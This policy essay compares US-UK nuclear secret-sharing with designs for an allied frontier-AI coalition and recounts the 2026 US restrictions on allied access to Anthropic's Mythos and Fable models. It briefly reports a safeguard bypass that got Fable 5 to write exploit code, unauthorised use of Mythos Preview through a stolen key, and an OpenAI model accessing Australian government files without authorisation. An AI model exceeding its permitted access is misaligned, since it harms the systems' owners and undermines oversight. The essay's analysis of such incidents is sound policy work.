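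In June 1958 Congress agreed to let the government share weapon designs, but only with allies that had made "substantial progress" of their own. Britain was the only ally that qualified, and the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July. At a meeting in August the Americans described nine weapon designs and the British described seven, some of which impressed the Americans. Britain also bought a complete submarine reactor, and after an amendment in 1959 the two countries traded plutonium, enriched uranium and weapon parts. The agreement made an exception to the ban without repealing it, and the US Code still forbids sharing restricted data with other nations except under a specific provision for cooperation.

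Britain therefore had to show that it could make advanced weapons, had something to trade, and could meet American security standards. Security seems to have mattered less at the end than in 1956. Congress was less worried about British leaks once the Russians appeared to be ahead.

### Did exclusion create the rival and competence end it?

The usual lesson from this history combines two partly true claims: that exclusion drove Britain to build a rival programme, and that the programme's success then restored American trust.

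Britain's leaders decided to seek a bomb in 1941, long before the McMahon Act. That year Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, warned against putting Britain at the mercy of even a trusted neighbour. Britain began contingency plans for plutonium in September 1945, while the wartime partnership was still formally in force. It would probably have wanted a bomb even with full American cooperation. But its programme might have been smaller, as its 1949 offer suggests, and the Americans might have had more say over it.

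The timing is a problem for the claim about competence. Britain tested an atomic bomb in 1952 but did not get full exchange for almost six years, and Eisenhower made his promise in October 1957, before Britain's successful hydrogen bomb test. He had disliked the McMahon Act for years, and Sputnik gave him the chance to persuade Congress. The shock of Sputnik best explains why exchange resumed when it did, but Britain was the only ally to get weapon designs because it had built weapons of its own.

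Technical competence was not enough to win France a close nuclear partnership with the United States. The Quebec Agreement kept atomic secrets from the French government, although French scientists worked in the wartime laboratory in Montreal. France tested its first atomic bomb in February 1960 and a hydrogen bomb in 1968, yet it never received an agreement as broad as Britain's. In 1964 the American government ordered officials to block exports that would help French nuclear weapons, and it held back powerful computers. President de Gaulle wanted a force independent of the United States, and in 1966 he took France out of NATO's military command. American officials began secretly helping the French programme in the early 1970s, when relations were better. Two cases cannot prove a rule, but the contrast with Britain suggests that the United States wanted a partner that was both capable and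 politically close.

The "substantial progress" test also rewarded what the ban was meant to discourage, because an ally that wanted American designs had to build bombs first. An AI coalition would create the same incentive if it gave access only to allies with frontier models. It would do better to require things it wants more of, such as a secure site or a good testing institute.

### Sharing benefits and sharing power

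A lead state can offer allies benefits without giving up much power. Benefit-sharing means giving an ally something useful, such as money, medicines or monitored use of a model, while leaving the balance of power between them roughly unchanged. Power-sharing means giving the ally new independent strength, such as a copy of the weights, or a right to decide, such as a veto over releasing a model.

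The nuclear partners shared both benefits and power. Britain gained power through its veto in the Quebec Agreement and the weapon designs it received in 1958. Under Project E, the United States supplied bombs for British aircraft but kept them in American custody, to be released only in war. Britain gained firepower that it could not use alone, much as hosted access gives an ally a model that it can't run alone. The line between benefits and power is not always clear. Hosted access to a model that is very good at hacking could make an ally much stronger against its neighbours, even if the ally gained no power over the lead state.

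Sharing benefits mainly raises V in the participation condition, while sharing power can also raise I and A. Lead states prefer to share benefits because they can withdraw them. Allies value benefits less for the same reason, and a promise of future benefits is even weaker.

Suppose the lead state promises an ally access worth 100 in three years if the ally closes a programme worth 60 now. If the promise has an 80 per cent chance of surviving each year, it has about a 51 per cent chance of surviving all three. The promise is therefore worth about 51, and the ally should refuse. If the ally accepts, its position gets worse as its engineers find other jobs. Once its own programme would be worth only 20, the lead state can keep the ally in the deal by offering slightly more than 20. Attlee was in roughly this position in 1946, when he asked for repayment for wartime sacrifices that Britain had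 already made.

A promise is more believable if the legislature has approved it and both sides carry out their parts in small steps. It also helps if the ally keeps supplying something the lead state needs. The Americans resumed negotiations in 1947 because they wanted Britain's uranium, but Britain could trade its stockpile only once. The Netherlands keeps supplying and maintaining chipmaking machines, so its leverage would last longer. None of this would restrain a lead state so far ahead that it neither needed its allies nor feared their reaction.

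Congress approved the 1958 agreement, and continuing trade supported it. In 2024 the governments extended it indefinitely. But the agreement also made Britain dependent on American weapons technology. The CIA noted in a 1974 assessment that Britain could not legitimately pass much of its nuclear and missile technology to others without American permission. For an AI partner, joining might similarly lower J, the value of working with anyone else.

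### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Belfield finds the nuclear comparison useful because frontier AI also depends on scarce, expensive equipment. He notes that each sensitive good covered by international nuclear export rules has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. He says the comparison would weaken if algorithms improved a lot or if developers could train large models across scattered sites. The comparison is more convincing for chips than for models.

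The American government owned its atomic secrets. The McMahon Act of 1946 transferred technical information from the wartime project to a government commission, cancelled private patents on weapons, and required FBI checks on people with access. Private companies own most frontier AI secrets today, and they want to sell their models abroad. Under a ban like the McMahon Act, they would therefore lose customers, and the government would lose allies. Private ownership also makes promises to share secrets harder to keep, since a president cannot hand over a company's training methods without a contract or a law. But an ally that quarrels with Washington may still have supporters in the companies, whereas Britain had no such supporters in 1946.

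AI models also lose their value much faster than bombs. A bomb built in 1945 could still destroy a city in 1958, so Britain could be two years behind and still have a deterrent. If algorithms keep improving threefold each year, an ally shut out of new methods for two years could need nine times as much computing power to keep up. A promise to share today's model in two years would be worth very little. A useful agreement would have to cover models that nobody has built yet, which could easily lead to disputes like the one between Truman and Attlee. But because models age quickly, the lead state would suffer less lasting damage if it wrongly trusted an ally.

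The biggest difference between the nuclear bargain and one over AI is that model weights are easy to copy. Each bomb needed scarce uranium or plutonium, so the United States could share a design and still influence how many weapons an ally built. If it shared weights, it could influence how widely an ally used them only through the supply of chips. Easy copying also makes an ally's competence harder to judge. Britain's tests showed that it could build a bomb, but an ally could distil an impressive model from an American one without being able to develop the next one. Excluded allies can also download capable open models, which gives them a better fallback than Britain had in 1946, though not a way to catch up with the frontier by themselves.

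## American limits on allied access to frontier models in 2026

In 2026 American companies and officials gave allies access to some of the most capable AI models, took it away and then partly restored it. The dispute was about hosted access, one of the lower levels of sharing, and did not involve transferring weights. But it was the first time the US government had to decide seriously which foreigners could use a model it considered dangerous.

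Most of the argument concerned one family of Anthropic models, and some press reports confuse the versions. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards so that the public can use it.

| Model | Release date in 2026 | Who could use it at first |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April | About 50 organisations, mostly American |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June | A small group of vetted organisations |
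| Fable 5 | 9 June | The public, in America and abroad |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Vetted American organisations |
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September | The public |

### Project Glasswing's foreign partners

Mythos Preview is very good at finding security flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system used in many firewalls. The same skill would help criminals, so Anthropic did not release the model to the public. In April the company gave hosted access to large firms such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. These first partners were mostly American companies, according to The Manila Times' *Anthropic expands access to powerful Mythos AI model* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's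 testing body, was among the first foreign organisations to try the model.

On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 new partners in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that each had to meet the company's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The company did not name the countries, but the *Financial Times* got a list from one unnamed person. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* repeats the list, which includes Britain, Canada, France, Japan and the Netherlands, the five allies in the invented case.

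Anthropic was in a hurry because it expected many other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. On that estimate, defenders had until some time between December 2026 and June 2027 to find and fix the worst flaws in their systems. A delay of a few months would use up much of an ally's time to do this.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the US government ordered it to suspend access to both for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States". The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and made no exception for allies, so it applied to a British government tester just as it did to a hacker in Russia. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the company had to disable both models for all its customers.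 Anthropic later explained that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

*Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter, and calls the measure the most sweeping of its kind. *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model after US government bans* (Gold, 2026) cites an Axios report that Anthropic would need a licence to export the models or even transfer them within the country.

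The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the exploit.

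Anthropic stood to benefit from that result. If it is correct, this bypass gave attackers nothing new. Officials could still reasonably have feared a worse one, since Anthropic expects that somebody will eventually find a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for what the company called a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, all of them American (Fortune, 2026). Fatimah (2026) puts the number at more than 100 companies and institutions. The department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

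The legal restriction lasted less than three weeks, but foreign users of Mythos 5 waited much longer for access. When the controls ended, Anthropic had restored the model only for American organisations and was still working with the government on access for its foreign partners. From July onwards, no published rule barred allies from using the model. Their access apparently depended on private talks between Anthropic and officials, so they had nothing to appeal against and could not plan for a set date.

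The order did not cover Mythos Preview, and some early users kept their access. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) names Cisco and the security firm Dragos. It also says that the order cut off ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Bloomberg's account is more plausible. It says that Anthropic had only proposed access in late May and that the two sides were still negotiating its type and scope, which would mean ENISA did not yet have access.

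### Mythos 5.1 and the British testers

Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported on 1 September that Mythos 5.1 would go only to vetted partners. AISI was not among them. In a letter that month, AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

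AISI's letter confirms the exclusion, but the explanations come from unnamed people. The *Financial Times* reported that comparable American organisations got early access and that British officials thought Anthropic was falling into line with the Trump administration. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* notes that Anthropic had not explained its decision.

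On 10 September the European Commission confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. The Commission's spokesman added that the agency would not get Mythos 5.1, as Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reported. ENISA therefore began with a model that Anthropic had already replaced. Anthropic had warned about rival models 100 days earlier, and ENISA had about 12 weeks left before the earliest date on which Anthropic expected them.

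Two weeks later Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Its unnamed sources said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official then confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard. A senior American official, also unnamed, defended it to Politico, saying that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model" (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). But AISI and the American government both helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, which is hard to reconcile with such a policy unless the Americans had finished their review first.

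Both companies had launched new models on 22 September, two days before Politico's story. Once a model is on sale, a British tester can use it like any other customer, so withholding it from AISI does little to keep it secret. But AISI loses the chance to find a problem before millions of people have the model, and probably the chance to test it with its safeguards turned off.

The Trump administration dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said publicly that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. His statement therefore confirms that AISI had access to new American models, but not that it had regained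 everything it had lost. Ministers have never confirmed a wider loss of access.

Anthropic also changed its own rules on October 6th, replacing its single level of special access for security work with three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1. Existing Glasswing members move to the highest tier, which is for testing critical systems such as power grids. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company reviews every application for that tier "in collaboration with the US government". Government red teams, which attack their own side's systems to find weaknesses, can apply for the middle tier by showing their skills, authority to run tests and security controls.

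This gives allies published criteria for the first time, which is an improvement on private negotiation. But a French power company that wants the highest tier now needs the American government to review its application, even though no export order is in force. Anthropic's page for the next version, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, describes its users only as vetted organisations and does not list their countries.

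### Theft, misuse, patching and bargaining power

Preventing theft is the least convincing explanation for the June order. Nobody had proposed sending weights abroad, and a ban on foreign users does not stop hackers from breaking into Anthropic's servers. The order might have reduced the risk from insiders, because it also covered foreign employees. It might also have slowed distillation, but the companies accused of that already use disguised accounts, and Anthropic's other models remained available to them.

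Concern about misuse fits the known facts much better. The government imposed the controls after a report of a safeguard failure, and lifted them after Anthropic had trained a filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. While the order was still in force, David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said he hoped that Anthropic would fix the problem and that Fable would then go back on general release (InfoQ, 2026).

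A ban by nationality is an odd response to misuse, since an American criminal can get around a safeguard as easily as a foreign one. Officials most likely chose it because existing law allowed it. American export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States, but they do not let the government recall a product from American customers. Americans lost access to the models only because Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign. If this explanation is right, the allies lost access as a side effect of a quick attempt to deal with one company's safeguards.

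That explanation does not cover Mythos 5. Its users were vetted and it was meant to have fewer safeguards, so officials learned nothing new about it from a bypass of Fable's filters. The first organisations to regain access were American companies that defend networks or run infrastructure, which suggests that officials also wanted American defenders to repair their systems first. If a model can find flaws in everybody's software, the country that uses it first can close its own gaps while others remain exposed. Officials spoke only of national security in general, so this motive is an inference from who benefited.

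Putting American systems first harms allies less when they use the same software. If an American company repairs a flaw in a widely used operating system, a hospital in Lyon gets the repair as well. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* says the company also offers $35 million in credits to organisations that help to secure open-source software, which anyone may use and modify. However, American companies do not repair software that a foreign ministry or power grid operator wrote for itself. Two British government pilots using frontier AI found more than 1,000 potential weaknesses, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. An ally without such a model would find weaknesses like these more slowly, or only after an attacker had found them.

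The order gave Washington bargaining power over Anthropic. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter seen by Reuters that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the Commerce Department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to important new models, staff to help test them and computing power.

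The government's pressure was not limited to one company. In the same month as the order, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. The order could be read as punishment for the company's earlier quarrel with the administration over military use of its models, but that would not explain the request to OpenAI. None of the reported conditions required anything of allied governments. The administration seems to have been bargaining with companies, and the allies bore some of the consequences without taking part in the negotiations.

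Bargaining power and security are harder to separate in the September request. An unreleased model with its safeguards off is sensitive, so a short American review before sharing it would be sensible. But a review without a time limit would also let officials decide how much Britain may know about models its citizens will soon use. President Trump's June executive order asked companies to offer the government new models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. A similar fixed limit on how long allied testers wait would have prevented much of the argument.

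### Unauthorised use through suppliers

The June ban restricted access by nationality, so it would not have addressed the technical flaw that data-labelling contractors exploited to get a digital key and use Mythos Preview without permission.

Anthropic's October rules address the problem much more directly. Organisations in the programme must replace digital keys at least every seven days, so a copied key would stop working within a week. However, a thief who could still exploit the flaw might take a new one. The two higher tiers also require background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outbound network traffic.

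The highest tier allows only 25 users per organisation, which would also help against distillation. A spy collecting 16 million answers, the number in Anthropic's February complaint, would have to take an average of 640,000 through each of the 25 accounts, and the company would almost certainly notice.

Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to look for misuse, which an allied defence ministry may not accept. The company is preparing a system that would run automated checks on requests and answers stored in the customer's own infrastructure. If it works, an ally could protect its secrets while Anthropic monitors for misuse.

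### How the allies responded

Britain responded mainly by lobbying. In September the government played down the dispute and stressed its close work with Washington, while Prime Minister Andy Burnham promoted AISI at the United Nations as a natural leader in AI safety. Narayan later said a summit with King Charles had brought ministers and technology executives together. Asked whether the new arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

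The EU institutions kept negotiating, and after more than three months they obtained the older model for ENISA. Some European lawmakers called the American ability to shut off access a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed its own AI.

In Canada, Rieger (2026) reported in *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI* that the June order had shocked the technology industry. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the order a "massive wake-up call" for anyone who had hoped that America would never use this leverage. Cohere would gain customers if foreign buyers came to distrust American suppliers, but people without a commercial interest could reach the same conclusion.

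Australia's experience in September shows why allies want to test models as well as use them, because a model can harm an ally even if that ally is refused access to it. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website.

In the participation condition, the events of 2026 raised each ally's estimate of the chance that America would cut it off. Even so, Britain and the European Commission put their main public efforts into regaining access, probably more because neither had a comparable model at home than because they trusted America. Those efforts are weak evidence that they would accept a deeper coalition, because hosted access requires very little of them.

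The dispute provides almost no evidence about whether allies can keep frontier secrets, because they received no weights and learned no training methods. The most sensitive material any allied government is known to have held during the dispute was AISI's test results, and the reported American objection was about the order of reviews rather than a leak.

These events are also weak evidence of how Washington would behave under a binding agreement. AISI tests models under voluntary arrangements with their developers, so neither the exclusion from Mythos 5.1 nor the September request broke a treaty. Officials might have honored a treaty with a notice period, or they might have overridden it on national security grounds, which they cited in June. But the speed of the June order should worry any government that plans to depend on a shared model. Anthropic received the letter on a Friday afternoon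 and announced the shutdown that evening, leaving allied ministers no time to negotiate.

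## Four coalition designs compared

The five allies in the invented case want different things, and no single arrangement would satisfy them all. Most proposals fit one of four designs. The United States could run one site and give allies hosted access, or it could license copies of the weights to approved sites in allied countries. The members could also govern and staff one site together, or the allies could build a model without the United States.

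| | One American site, hosted access | Licensed weights abroad | Joint site, mixed staff | Middle powers alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places that hold the weights | One, plus a backup | Six, if every ally takes a copy | One, or more if members insist on hosting | Every main facility and every licensed body |
| People who know the whole | A small American staff | The same staff, since foreign custodians only guard and run the model | Coordinators from six countries | Coordinators from five countries, many newly recruited |
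| Legal systems | One | Six, plus EU law | The host's law and a treaty | Each host's law, plus American export rules on chips |
| Ally's protection against a cut-off | A promised notice period | Strong for this model, weak for the next | A vote, and perhaps part of the key | Strong for the model, weak for chips |
| Who detects a breach | American agencies | The host, then inspectors | A joint security office | The members' own services |
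| Who punishes it | The United States, by ending access | The United States, by withholding the next model | The members, by a vote that the host might ignore | The members, by a vote |

Licensing sends the weights abroad but can keep the training methods at home, because a French custodian can guard and run a model without knowing how to build its successor. A joint site may hold the only copy of the weights, but researchers from six countries learn the training methods there and eventually take that knowledge home. Which design is riskier depends on whether the coalition has more to lose from the theft of a model or of a training method.

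### Belfield's ranking

Belfield compares private, national and allied projects on seven properties. He ranks the allied project first on five, including safety and legitimacy, and last on feasibility. On security, he ranks the national project first, the allied one second and private companies third.

Belfield puts companies last because governments can impose much stricter checks on staff, buildings and networks. He doubts that a company would adopt SL4 or SL5 on its own, since the rules would slow its research and drive away recruits. He puts allies second because they give hostile services more people to recruit and more chances of sabotage. He says the case of Klaus Fuchs influences this debate, but points out that several of the other atomic spies were American.

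He also thinks strict rules could reduce the added risk. The United States already shares secrets with allies through NATO, the Five Eyes and AUKUS, its defence pact with Britain and Australia. In each case, the allies have convinced the United States that their security is good enough. For AI, he suggests putting the computing clusters in the United States and having American agencies run their physical, cyber and personnel security.

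Under that condition, an allied project would have the same guards and buildings as a national one. The extra risk would come mainly from the foreigners who work there or see its plans. If allies only send requests to a hosted model, that risk is small. But Belfield also considers licensing weights to bodies abroad, where American agencies would not be in charge. His argument does not show that six sites under six governments would be safer than one well-defended company, so the ranking is much stronger support for hosted access than for licensing.

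### Would allies accept American guards?

British scientists worked under General Groves's rules at Los Alamos because Britain could not build the bomb alone during the war. Allies without a frontier model are in a similar position today. Japan and the Netherlands, which mainly want to use the model, would lose very little by letting Americans guard it.

Canada would find the condition harder to accept. Belfield notes that many American government facilities require staff to be citizens, or even to have been born in the country. Without exceptions, this rule would exclude the Canadian researchers whose talent is one of his reasons for including allies. American officials alone would decide who qualified for an exception. Zelikow and colleagues warn that American arms-export rules are bound to obstruct multinational work. They add that top researchers come from many countries, and that enough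 of them must believe the project protects more than one country.

The allies would probably worry more about who controls access. Belfield expects the American government to make the decisions while the allies are "notified or consulted" and keep the right to leave. The order of June 2026 showed how much could depend on those decisions. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes allied reactions to the order as mixed. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, suggests that more such restrictions may follow.

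Even so, some allied protests were requests for better treatment within an American system. The *Open Letter Opposing the Suspension of Australian and US Allies Access* (2026), dated the day after the order, urged Australia's government to seek an "explicit allied carve-out". Before NATO's July summit, European allies were demanding access to American models while building their own defence AI, according to The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit*.

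Most allies would therefore probably accept American guards if a treaty limited when the United States could cut off their access to the model, though France would probably still refuse. The agency that protects a building doesn't also need to decide which governments may use the model inside.

### Shared keys at a joint project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains an unusually detailed plan for joint control. Forethought, a research organisation, defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. The project would have nine founders: the Five Eyes countries, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

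If the technology allows, the project would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. These measures are meant to stop the United States from taking over the project once it has built AGI.

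Dividing the weights would also hinder thieves. If each founder had an independent 10 per cent chance of losing its part in a year, the chance of a thief getting the six parts needed would be less than one in ten thousand. However, this protects only stored weights. The weights must be readable on the chips that run the model, so a thief could get them without collecting the parts by breaking into a working data centre, and the plan would put data centres in several countries.

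The kill switches also create a risk of sabotage. If any of the nine founders could use one alone, a saboteur would need to gain control of only one switch. If each switch had a 2 per cent chance a year of falling into the wrong hands, the chance that at least one did would be about 17 per cent a year. Requiring three founders to act together would cut the risk of sabotage to less than 0.1 per cent a year and still let a few allies stop an American takeover.

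Holding parts of the weights would protect the allies better than their votes would. Since the other members would have only 48 per cent of the votes, no major decision could pass against American wishes. Enforcing the treaty counts as a major decision, so the members could never suspend the United States for breaking it. But any four founders could block a new model by refusing to help decrypt its weights, as long as nobody already had a readable copy.

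Forethought concedes that involving more countries could make security harder than in a purely American project. A single joint site would avoid some of the added risk, but one country would have to host it. A treaty could bar the host's police from entering without permission, though it would not physically stop a government determined to break it.

### Middle powers without the United States

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with considerable AI talent and resources that cannot stay at the frontier alone. The earlier figures on computing capacity come from this Oxford report. The partnership would have a few main facilities, fewer than it has members, and would also use other computing centres. Countries could join at different levels, from founding member to research partner.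 For illustration, the plan assumes that the partnership would license its models.

Abecassis and colleagues treat security mainly as a matter of not depending on foreign providers. Such a provider could copy a government's data, tamper with a model or cut off service, so they want the partnership to use as little foreign-owned computing as possible. They also want its rules to protect members' existing intellectual property, provide for sharing jointly developed trade secrets, and take account of national security risks. But they set no security level for the weights and do not say who would vet staff, inspect facilities or respond to a theft. It is understandable that a short political proposal omits these details, but they are much of what a government would need to know before joining.

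Some of the partnership's attractions would make its secrets harder to keep. Abecassis and colleagues hope to "call home" leading researchers. By their count, 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. They expect a promise of transparency to attract some of these people. Researchers who came for openness might be unhappy working in sealed compartments, and the partnership would have to vet them without months of delay.

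The partnership might also have to train across several sites because, according to Uppsala University (2026), frontier training has needed more power than any single European site can supply. This would probably put weights in more places and slow the work. In an experiment Belfield cites, training a small model this way took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long.

Spending on security would also leave less money for chips. In October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had computing power equal to about 79,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, compared with 1,079,000 for the United States. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* reports that five American technology companies were expected to spend more than $700 billion on capital investments in 2026, much of it for AI. It concludes that no coalition of middle powers could come close to matching this.

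Britain or France could plausibly bring one site to SL4 within a few years, since both have long guarded nuclear secrets. SL5 is much less likely, because even American companies do not expect to be able to reach it before 2028 or 2029. The partnership would also depend on American chips and their software updates, although one of its main aims is to depend less on America. It might also get fewer warnings about spies such as Fuchs and Maclean, whom American codebreakers exposed. Existing intelligence agreements would probably continue, but Washington might be slower to help a competitor.

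A model some way behind the frontier is a less valuable target, so the partnership might never face a top-priority operation by a leading state. But this advantage would disappear if the partnership caught up.

So far, cooperation among these countries has been much more modest. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, Britain's technology secretary, said that Britain would work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). She meant sharing lessons from AISI's tests of models, which is much easier than guarding weights together.

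### One merged project or several

An American-led coalition would also have to decide what to do with the frontier projects that American companies already run. Belfield considers gradually merging them into the allied project if that project goes well. He argues that bringing the largest training runs together would allow much better protection against state espionage than companies provide. But he warns that it would also concentrate power, and he does not claim to settle the debate.

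Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) gives the fullest account of the security arguments for and against merging projects. A merged project would have fewer security systems that could fail and perhaps fewer models to protect. It would probably have more money for security than any single company and better access to the government's own defenders. But it would also be a more attractive target, so rivals might attack it harder and earlier, before its defences were ready. And because some weaknesses increase with the number of people and buildings rather than the number of projects, a large enough merged project could have a bigger attack surface than all the projects it replaced.

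A merged project would also have more to lose from a single theft. In the earlier invented example, three companies together have a 49 per cent yearly chance of a theft. Suppose a theft would erase the United States' lead, which is one year with separate companies and would be two years if they merged. Merging would then reduce the expected loss only if the merged project's yearly chance of a theft were below about 24 per cent. If each attempt has an independent 10 per cent chance of success, that yearly chance would be 19 per cent with two attempts a year, which is low enough, but 27 per cent with three, which is too high.

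Forethought expects China to have the resources and a particularly strong motive to attack a merged project, so it thinks merging is more likely to protect weights from weaker thieves than from China. That is a drawback for a coalition whose main aim is to stay ahead of China. The United States could instead provide strong security for several companies, or require it of them, though the researchers say they are not security experts. Overall, they guess that merging would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but they are very uncertain.

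Hendrycks and colleagues make a broader case against a central project, citing the risk of sabotage as well as theft. Satellites could easily spot a huge computing site in the desert, and a rival that feared permanent American dominance might attack it before the project finished its work. The rival could start by corrupting training data or disrupting cooling and power, and in an extreme case use missiles. Building the data centre underground could take three to five times as long and still would not stop hackers or insiders.

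Belfield thinks including allies would make an attack less likely, because rivals would be less afraid of a surprise move by one leader. This is plausible, but including allies would do little to reassure a rival that considers the whole coalition hostile.

Theft and sabotage require different precautions. A second working site gives thieves another target, but lets the project continue if somebody destroys the first. The coalition could instead keep an encrypted backup in another country, with the keys divided among several members and no chips there to run the model. This would preserve the weights with much less risk of theft, but it would not replace the lost computing power.

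A compulsory security standard for the existing companies looks like a better first step than a merger. It would protect models that are already at risk without creating a more valuable target, and the companies would need most of the same security improvements before they could safely merge.

### Rules for entry, inspection and suspension

A minimum standard and joint inspection can improve both security and cohesion (the members' willingness to stay together) if they also apply to the lead state. The other rules involve more of a trade-off between the two, though good terms can reduce it.

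| Rule | Effect on security | Effect on cohesion |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum standard before entry | Better | Better if weak members get help, worse if they do not |
| Graduated admission | Better, because new members start with fewer secrets | Better if members can move up, worse if ranks are permanent |
| Joint inspection | Better, despite some risk from the inspectors | Better if every member has to admit them |
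| Suspension after a breach | Better if quick, worse if it discourages reporting | Worse, unless members agree the terms beforehand |
| Guaranteed service for members in good standing | Slightly worse, because cutting off a suspect takes longer | Much better |

A minimum standard of SL4 for every site that holds frontier weights would be awkward for the lead state, because the leading American companies are probably at about SL3 and would fail. Exempting them would give allies a good reason to distrust the rule. The coalition could instead set the same deadline for every site and refuse to send weights to new sites until they meet the standard. Partners with hosted access would only need to meet a lower standard for their accounts and devices.

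Zelikow and colleagues propose graduated circles of membership. A small group, built around the British and American testing institutes, would do the most dangerous defensive work. A larger group would include the countries that supply chips and equipment, and an even wider community of institutes could include China. They would not automatically admit every Five Eyes country, but they see that alliance's shared counterintelligence as a useful model.

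This arrangement limits how many people learn the most sensitive secrets, but countries in the outer circles may feel second-class. When the American export rule of 2025 put Poland and Portugal in a lower group, the European Commission objected the same day. Published criteria for moving to an inner circle would help. Promotion should depend on inspections and simulated attacks. Time without a known breach should not be enough, since Fuchs spied for about eight years before anyone found out.

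Joint inspection is most valuable when each country can inspect the others, including the United States, but the inspectors learn how the defences work. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could one day inspect rival states' projects, examining code and commands on site and reporting only whether a project had broken the rules. Among allies, such systems could reduce the number of foreign inspectors. However, an attacker who tampered with one could use it to hide a theft, so the members would still need people to check it.

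Suspension protects secrets only if it doesn't encourage members to hide their mistakes. Suppose a member discovers a breach at its own site and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the others will find out if it says nothing. If the penalty is a year's suspension either way, the member faces a full year if it reports the breach but about 3.6 months on average if it stays silent, so a selfish member stays silent. If a reported breach led to only a three-month suspension, reporting would be the better choice.

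The coalition should also separate the emergency response from the punishment. In Forethought's 2026 plan, enforcing the treaty requires a two-thirds vote, which could take too long during a theft. A joint security office could close the affected site immediately, and the members could decide later whether to suspend the country.

Guaranteed service depends on a clear definition of good standing. Forethought proposes two tests for countries outside its project. These countries must not train models above a size limit, initially set at 10²⁷ operations, without permission, and must not attack member countries. In return, they could buy hosted access and would receive a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that failed either test would lose all AI-related trade. Because both tests concern a country's conduct, a government would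 know in advance what could lead to losing access. The June 2026 order, by contrast, shut out allied users whose governments had broken no rule.

The lead state would still need an exception for emergencies. It could limit the exception to a particular site or model, apply it equally to American users and set an expiry date. These limits might mean cutting off a compromised partner more slowly than the lead state would like. But reliable hosted access would give allies less reason to demand the weights or build separate models, which could do more for security than a faster cut-off. Japan and the Netherlands might well be satisfied with such a guarantee. France would probably still want its own copy of the weights, because a future American government could break the agreement.
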